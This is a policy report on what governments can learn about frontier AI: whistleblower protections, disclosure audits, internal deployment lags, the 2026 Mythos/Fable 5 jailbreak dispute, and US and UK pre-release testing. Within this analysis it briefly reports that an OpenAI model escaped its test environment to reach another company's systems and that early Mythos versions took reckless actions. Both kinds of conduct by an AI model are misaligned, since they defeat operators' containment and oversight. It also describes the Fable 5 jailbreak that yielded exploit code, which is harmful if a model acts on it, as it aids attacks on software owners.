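Some people at AI companies also want governments to know more because they are worried about the technology. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading developers called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. According to Huamani, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Such statements are more credible when the people making them have something to lose, but outsiders can't easily tell sincere concern from self-interest, because a company that is falling behind would also benefit if everyone slowed down.

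### Individual researchers

Researchers may know about a capability before their employer is ready to disclose it, but they usually can't discuss it freely. In mid-2024, many staff at American AI companies had signed non-disclosure agreements, and no federal law specifically protected them if they reported a danger. No federal office was responsible for receiving voluntary reports about AI capabilities, so even a researcher willing to take the risk might not have known whom to contact.

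Researchers can have a financial reason to stay silent. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion article. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve illegal acts.

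Only a few companies build the most capable models, so a researcher with a reputation for revealing secrets could struggle to find similar work. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the firing and gave another reason, which she disputes. Either way, the timing might have made her colleagues more reluctant to speak.

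The main legal change since 2024 is California's SB 53, which protects employees who disclose safety risks only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An employee who notices an early warning sign may not know whether the eventual harm would be large enough to count.

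Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections. Neither proposal had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it, so their article is a better guide to gaps in the law than to possible drawbacks.

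An OpenAI model reportedly escaped its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of substantial and specific dangers, but only from government employees. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of illegal acts.

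Outside evaluators have similar problems. They need the company's permission to test unreleased models, usually have to sign confidentiality agreements, and may hope the company will hire them again. The amendment to the defence bill would protect contractors as well as employees, which could help evaluators the company pays but might not help an academic who tests a model without a contract.

Some findings are legally risky in themselves, for both employees and outsiders. American law punishes people who receive or mishandle nuclear secrets without authorisation, and it isn't clear how this applies to a tester who gets a model to reveal them. To confirm that a model had designed a working illegal drug, a chemist might have to make it, which could be a crime. A tester in either position has reason to stop before the evidence is conclusive, or to tell nobody about it.

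Whistleblower laws would do little for ordinary foresight exercises, even if Congress passed the strongest version. They protect warnings about danger, but a scenario team also wants to know which research methods look promising, what staff expect next year's models to do, and which problems remain unsolved. A researcher who shares this information without permission may be breaking a contract. Companies could instead give particular employees written permission to discuss agreed subjects with the team, and officials could request this permission when they send the invitation.

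## Audits of what AI companies have made public

Foresight teams usually begin with published documents, even if company staff later give them information in private. The British scenarios of 2026, for example, drew heavily on announcements and safety reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. Several groups of researchers have audited documents like these by listing facts a company could disclose and checking which it has published.

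### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and one another, and report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive audit of these promises.

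The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. It then collected what the 16 companies had published about their own conduct by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. The results for individual indicators are more useful for judging what a foresight team can find out.

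| What the public evidence had to show | Companies that met the standard |
|---|---|
| The company reports its models' capabilities | 16 of 16 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| It reports safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

Wang and colleagues thought market forces explained the perfect result for capabilities, since a strong score helps sell a model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly, earned the point for sharing with government. Selling AI to the government or testifying before Congress did not count. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the team gave credit only for sharing that went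 beyond publication.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 per cent. The average is 23 per cent in the paper's detailed results, where the software company Palantir has full marks instead of the zero used in the summary figure. Either way, most companies had published nothing showing how they protected their weights.

A zero in this audit means only that the team found no public evidence. A company that briefed officials in confidence every week would get the same score as one that never spoke to them. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and some companies may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. Two in 16 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how many companies shared information with officials. Judging what governments learned in private requires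 other evidence, such as records of governments' own tests.

Some high scores are also unreliable. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, largely because companies that made no such models automatically received full marks. The audit also has no baseline from before 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

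*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the third edition of an annual study, is a broader audit that measures how much companies disclose about their main models, whether or not they have promised to. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The research team gathered the information itself for the other six, including Anthropic.

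The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. Training data and computing power are also on Belfield's list of facts that companies could give governments before a training run begins.

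Companies publish many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to reproduce the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and such overlap can inflate scores.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Changes in method account for part of this apparent rise and fall in companies' openness. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports for the first time, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team added several low-scoring companies and made some indicators harder to satisfy, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

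It is fairer to compare only the companies scored in both years, although they too faced the harder indicators. Six of them scored lower in the second year: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Meta and Mistral account for 66 of the 93 points lost. The clearest evidence of declining transparency is when a company stops publishing information it once published. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10²³ operations. In 2025 it gave no figure, even though it was among the three most transparent companies.

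A company can score high even if its documents aren't useful for foresight. Only one of the 100 indicators directly covers upcoming models, and most of the rest concern a flagship model already on the market. IBM could explain everything about its own models and still tell officials little about the most capable systems, which other companies build.

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a very high one. In the White House audit, however, the Forum's six members took the top six places. The most likely reason for the difference is that the White House commitments emphasised safety work, which the biggest developers do and write about, while the index also covers details of data and computing power that they keep private. The two audits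 are not fully independent evidence, because they use similar methods and share two authors.

### What model cards leave out

Developers describe a model and its tests in a model card, or system card. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 such cards. Technical categories of information appeared in more than 90 per cent of them, but categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. The leading developers may do better, since the study describes OpenAI's safety sections for GPT-5 as the most extensive it reviewed and Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4.5 as the most detailed.

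Even a very long system card can contain few of the facts that companies guard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release because of its skill at cyberattacks, runs to more than 240 pages. It describes the sources of the training data in a single sentence, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The card covers the model's behavior in tests in detail, but it contains almost nothing that would help a reader predict the next model.

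Some popular products have no public card. In July 2026, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed 14 widely used image and video generators for tests related to child safety. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's two Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The paper cautions that companies may have safeguards they have not documented. These products also matter less to most national scenarios than the leading language models.

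The timing of a card matters as well as its contents. In the transparency index, a company earns the point for evaluating capabilities only if it publishes the results when it releases the model. If the results come out weeks later, officials have to prepare for the release without them.

### Three kinds of information asymmetry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists information asymmetries among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but they leave much of this undisclosed. More than 100 experts guided the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

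Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. They add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, including the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

Few universities or ministries could afford to check an AI developer's account by training a comparable model, whereas in many sciences a researcher who doubts a published result can repeat the experiment. The cost of developing the leading AI models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

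Leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public. Better documentation of released models would not cover these systems. The report synthesizes existing research, and three of the index's authors helped write it, so its account of undisclosed training data partly restates the index's findings.

### Models inside the companies

Companies have no standard way to report on internal deployment (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). The information they publish is scattered across product announcements, system cards and interviews. OpenAI has written that its researchers used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average.

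Executives have said more about their plans. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dates like these are useful to a scenario team even though outsiders can't check the company's progress.

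Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures. Four would be especially useful for foresight:

- scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner;
- the share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to its internally deployed models;
- how long these models usually work without human direction, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days;
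- the proportion of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews.

The share of computing power could reveal a company's research strategy, and a sharp rise in that share might lead rivals to speed up. A company that admitted to giving its models a lot of autonomy might attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues, much like Belfield, therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted auditors. They concede that regulators might still object to what companies disclose.

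*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility, which it called speculative, that companies tested internal models less thoroughly than released ones. Two companies have since published some information about this. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview before letting most staff use it, its first review of this kind. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an evaluation that the model must pass before internal use. These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover safeguards more than how the models have changed the pace of research.

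### The delay between internal use and release

The best estimates of the delay come from a few models whose histories are partly public. Buck and Anders discuss two OpenAI models in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, an article from the research group Redwood Research. Anthropic gave exact dates for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Earliest known point | Public disclosure | Delay |
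|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of the main training stage, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | In existence as "Q*" by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | At least 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | System card, 7 April 2026, without general release | 42 days |

Averaging these delays would be misleading because they measure different things. GPT-4 needed further training and testing after its main training stage, and Q* was probably not yet the finished o1. Only the Mythos Preview delay is measured from a known date of internal use. Many other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also appear to have been used internally before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

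Even a 42-day delay in disclosure can matter. When Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, the most capable model in its latest risk report was still Claude Opus 4.6, which the company described as significantly weaker than Mythos Preview. An official who relied on Anthropic's public documents in March 2026 would have underestimated how capable its models already were. The size of such an error depends on the pace of progress. If METR's time horizon for software tasks doubles every three months, as it roughly did up to February 2026, a 42-day delay would hide an increase of nearly 40 per cent in the length of task a model can complete, and a seven-month delay would hide a fivefold increase.

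Buck and Anders estimate that knowing everything an employee of a leading AI company learns at work would give a well-connected outside researcher about 2.5 months of foresight. This is a guess, though it is close to the median answer of the company staff Buck asked. A typical official hears less industry gossip than Buck does and would probably gain more. Buck and Anders argue that competition has shortened the delay between finishing a model and releasing it. They expect the delay to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

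Newer evidence suggests that a gap between internal and public models persisted at Anthropic through much of 2026. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* used a METR chart that dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. From late February to late September, internal models were ahead of public ones by an average of about 5 points on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That lead would equal six months of progress if the index rose by 10 points a year, or three months if it rose by 20.

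Some models may never be released. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) reported such fears at both companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Journalists can learn about unreleased models before any official document describes them, but leaks are a haphazard way to inform a government.

Some researchers had expected more secrecy of this kind. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20 per cent expected a public release. Interviewees thought that secrecy could give a company a lead in research, but that leaks, a culture of boasting and the need for revenue would work against it.

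Amodei has suggested a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes also requiring that the model be available to the public for at least 90 days of that period. Outsiders could then examine every model before the company used it to help build the next one. The rule would be hard to apply to a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release because of the harm it might do.

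### Selective disclosure and other explanations

Several of these results look like selective disclosure. Every company in the White House audit reported capabilities, but fewer than a third reported safety evaluations. Companies also publish benchmark scores without the information about training data that might make the scores less impressive.

Vague promises could also explain part of the pattern. The White House asked companies to empower their safety teams and protect children without saying what would count as doing so. Even trained scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the ratings, so companies could easily have read the commitments differently too. Some promises were also a poor fit for the companies that signed them, since a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

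In the transparency index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored consistently higher than those that also serve consumers, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy. Scores were less closely related to whether a company lets anyone download its models' weights. Among companies that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how highly each company prioritizes transparency.

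Training computation is a good test of these explanations because a vague request can't explain why a company doesn't disclose it. It is a single number, the index lists it explicitly, and any company that trains a model has a good idea of it. A company that leaves it out has almost certainly chosen to. The company may not be hiding bad news, though, since disclosure would mainly reveal its costs and methods to rivals. Safety evaluations are harder to interpret because, as in Dye's model, a company that publishes none may have nothing to report.

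The audits mostly record whether a company disclosed something, not how favorable it was, so they can't show whether the results companies omit are worse than the ones they publish. The Mythos Preview card is evidence against the suspicion that companies publish only good news, since Anthropic described reckless actions by early versions of the model and admitted to warning signs about keeping future risks low. But a company with a reputation for caution may benefit from such admissions, and the news that a model can find unknown flaws in major operating systems is also good advertising. To test properly for selective disclosure, an auditor would need a list of every evaluation the company had run, published or not.

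## What governments learned about unreleased models, 2023 to 2026

Companies mostly publish information about finished models, usually on or after the day of release. Officials who test a model before release can see for themselves what it does. Leading developers promised British officials this kind of access in 2023, and two of them signed agreements with American officials in 2024. Both governments have depended on the companies' consent since then, and outsiders know about the arrangements largely because of disputes over them.

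### Promises to Britain and agreements with the United States

The promises companies made in 2023 were vague about whether they had to provide every future model, and the companies kept them unevenly. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promises by June 2024. OpenAI had given the British institute models after launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had provided any earlier. Officials who test a model only after launch may find faults, but they get no warning before its release.

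Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico in April 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement." Haven describes some of the difficulties. A company has to give outsiders secure access to a valuable product and fit their tests into its release schedule. Submitting only a model takes the company little time, but testers learn less than they would from continuing discussions with its staff, which require more from both sides. Those discussions would probably be more useful to a foresight team than the test scores, because staff can explain which abilities they expect to improve next.

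In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to models before and after release. The institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The parties did not publish the full agreement, and the press release did not specify what would count as a serious finding or what would happen if a company ignored one. That summer the British institute shared test results with its American counterpart, so when a company gave one country access to a model, officials in the other could also learn about it.

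Under the American agreements, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that companies had never released, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get, so that testers could check whether the models could help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that would be hard to control. No law required the companies to do this, so the testing is good evidence that voluntary access can give a government information it would otherwise lack. The total does not show how many tests took place before release, or how long before.

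### Mythos Preview and the agreements of May 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release. It gave about 40 organisations access and named only 12 of them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, was among the unnamed organisations, according to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the AI Security Institute.

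The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was then trying to stop its suppliers from using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department had declared it a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that civilian agencies, meanwhile, were asking the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos. The Energy and Treasury departments were interested because they help protect the electric grid and the financial system. An American foresight team's department would have affected what the team could learn about Mythos that month.

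Officials also disagreed about how far to believe Anthropic. One told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model to see where the frontier was, but accused the company of using "fear tactics" to find friends in government. The suspicion was reasonable, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. Agencies that could run the model could check the warning, but the rest had to decide whether to trust the company.

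That April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss government use of Mythos and the company's security practices. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, starting around late April. It does not give the date when any of them first learned what Mythos could do. That date would matter a great deal for judging foresight, because Anthropic's staff had been using the model since 24 February.

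On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also let the government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web attributes the expansion partly to alarm over Mythos. Until then, the US centre had agreements with only two of the five companies, so for 21 months it could have been unaware of a major advance at Google or xAI until the product came out. The new agreements gave the centre no power to delay a release, and the companies could withdraw at any time. Rozen, Acharya and Shakil of Reuters report that details of the agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

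### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the NSA a central role in government access to AI models. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for access. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask for a ruling on a model still under development, and may help officials choose the trusted partners that receive a covered model after the government's access window of up to 30 days.

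The length of the window had been negotiated. An earlier version of the order would have allowed up to 90 days, but Trump postponed signing it in May, saying he disliked parts of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). METR's time horizon measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At its recent pace, it would double over 90 days, but grow by only about a quarter over 30 days and a tenth over 14.

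How much warning the window gives also depends on how long a company has already been using the model. If Anthropic had followed these rules for Mythos Preview and its partners had first received the model on 7 April, officials could have started testing on 8 March, only 12 days after internal use began. With GPT-4, they would have missed about six of the seven months between the main stage of training and release.

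The order fits its stated purpose of protecting computer systems, but it leaves out much of what a general foresight exercise needs. Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. The most capable models will probably cross it anyway, because models that are good at programming tend to be good at hacking, but the classified tests need not measure how well a model does accounting, designs experiments or speeds up AI research. The 30-day window is counted back from a planned release, so a model that a company keeps for its own use has no window unless the company volunteers one. The order also does not cover training plans or computing power, two of the items Belfield thought companies should share before a model exists.

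Even the cyber results may not reach a foresight team. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with planners in departments such as health or labor. Officials who get access also face limits on how they may use and disclose what they learn. Those limits might reassure a company that wants to protect trade secrets, but they could also prevent a tester from telling a foresight team that its assumptions are out of date.

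Companies also face uncertainty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its site WSGR Data Advisor, notes that the order neither defines "advanced cyber capabilities" nor sets a deadline for the government's answer. The clause denying any authority for compulsory licensing applies to only one section of the order and does not limit officials' powers under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor adds that the clause does not address export controls, for which a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate. A developer that asks whether its model crosses the threshold may therefore give the government grounds to restrict it.

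### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Anthropic worked with the American government to release Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by then, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

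Both governments had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Together with private testers and Anthropic's staff, they had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But Anthropic disclosed that the British institute had made progress towards one in early testing, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Anthropic also warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

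On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak Anthropic's most powerful models. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

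Administration officials claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, had known that a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue". About two weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos.

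Anthropic disputed most of this. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company said Anthropic had not refused to deal with Amazon's report, and had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without any threat of export controls. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The statement describes the government's tests but does not mention an approval.

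The two sides settled within three weeks. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

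### Was candour punished, or was too little shared?

Other developers could conclude from June that they should say less, if they think the government punished Anthropic for being open about its models' dangers, or that they should say more, if they think it punished Anthropic for telling officials too little.

Some evidence supports the first reading. Anthropic had publicly described Mythos as dangerous, let two governments test Fable and admitted that its safeguards would probably fail one day. Officials then faulted the company for having known that a jailbreak was possible. The government did not recall Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, although Anthropic reports that these and every other model it tried could produce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

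But the controls followed a warning from Amazon, which could have found the same technique no matter how little Anthropic had said in April. OpenAI came under pressure too, and at the administration's request it limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners before releasing it more widely (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*; Wingrove and Metz). Officials may also have had reason to treat Fable differently, because it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 and a better jailbreak might expose abilities that weaker models lack.

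The second reading best fits the dispute over foreign access. If the White House found out only afterwards who was using Mythos, Anthropic had failed to tell it something it clearly cared about. The source close to the company, however, said Anthropic had always worked closely with the government on expanding access. In either case, the information was about a customer rather than the model's capabilities.

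The charge of too little sharing is weaker for Fable itself. Anthropic had openly stated the risk that officials accused it of ignoring. It also could not have followed the order's timetable. A 30-day window before the 9 June launch would have opened on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order, and agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. Officials who accused the company of not honouring the order must have meant the order's spirit or some informal understanding.

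Both sides could be sincere in their conflicting claims about approval. The order gives at least six offices a part in reviewing models, including the Treasury, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, so one of them might have told Anthropic to go ahead without asking the others. Axios does not name the official or office that Anthropic says approved, and any approval would have come before the framework existed.

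Officials and Anthropic may have known much the same facts but disagreed about what they meant. Officials saw a failed safeguard, while Anthropic saw an ordinary defensive task that its filters normally blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic later observed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed scoring each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's own tests. That suits Anthropic, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the standard.

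Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, anonymous officials and other sources. Anthropic, for example, is the source of the claim that researchers at the US centre found Fable's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Amazon's report and the government's assessment of it would be better evidence. Even those would not show how much the Pentagon dispute had damaged relations, though a White House official told Axios that the dispute was completely unrelated.

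In response to the pressure, Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide its threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government testing. These promises are voluntary, and officials would learn far more from them about security than about where AI research is heading.

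The effect on other companies is harder to see because companies don't announce decisions to keep quiet, but investors noticed the cost. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention "hugely bearish", and the article explains that investors may value AI companies less if officials can delay their best products. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public only weeks before the controls. An alarming disclosure to the government could affect the valuation of a company in that position.

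### A framework that only participants could read

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Only participating companies would receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

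The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. Their help may have made the framework more practical, but it also meant that the three companies commented on how much of their own work the government would see. Outsiders could not read what they had changed.

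Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that firms the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the framework. The government would then be best informed about the developers it already knew. Foresight teams also need to hear about small companies with unexpected methods, which are among the least likely to attend a White House meeting.

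On 9 September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). CBS News reported that it was still unpublished the next day. According to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, leaked details suggested that the framework did not address many of the main safety concerns. Nobody outside the process could properly test that criticism or the administration's confidence in its work.

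Parts of such a framework can reasonably be kept secret. If developers knew the exact cyber tests, they could train models to do well or badly on them, and a precise threshold might help attackers choose a model. These reasons apply less to the basic terms, such as how long access lasts, which agencies receive the results and whether officials can use them for planning. Without seeing those terms, even a foresight team in another American department might not know what to ask for.

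### Britain waits its turn

In September 2026, Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed on 10 September by *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The report said this caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had reported a second such refusal within a month.

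The first reports made this look like the company's choice. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes both reports and traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

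Anthropic appears to have withheld Mythos 5.1 at its own government's request, so anyone in London who followed the theory of unravelling and took the withholding as bad news about the model would probably have been wrong. This problem differs from commercial secrecy, and a better relationship between British officials and the company would not have solved it.

The administration official told Politico that the policy had been for Americans to test every new frontier model first. But the British institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or it had allowed British tests before release as long as American ones came first. The difference matters because the institute would still have time to warn ministers if its tests were delayed by a few days, but not if they were delayed until after release.

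The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could once again give Britain early access to their models. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately replied to Reuters. The British government had lost some access to new American models and apparently regained it within about a month, without any change in British law.

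This instability matters for the British foresight scenarios because a member of the institute worked on their latest update. If a future team relied on the institute's access and then lost it, the scenarios might become outdated unnoticed. The reports of the September request mention only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company, Google, is also American.

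### The US centre and the White House

American foresight teams have a related difficulty, because the office with the most testing experience has become less visible. After the June order, the administration told the US centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause does not stop the centre from briefing other departments privately, but planners who used to read the reports now have to know whom to ask, and allied governments may get nothing.

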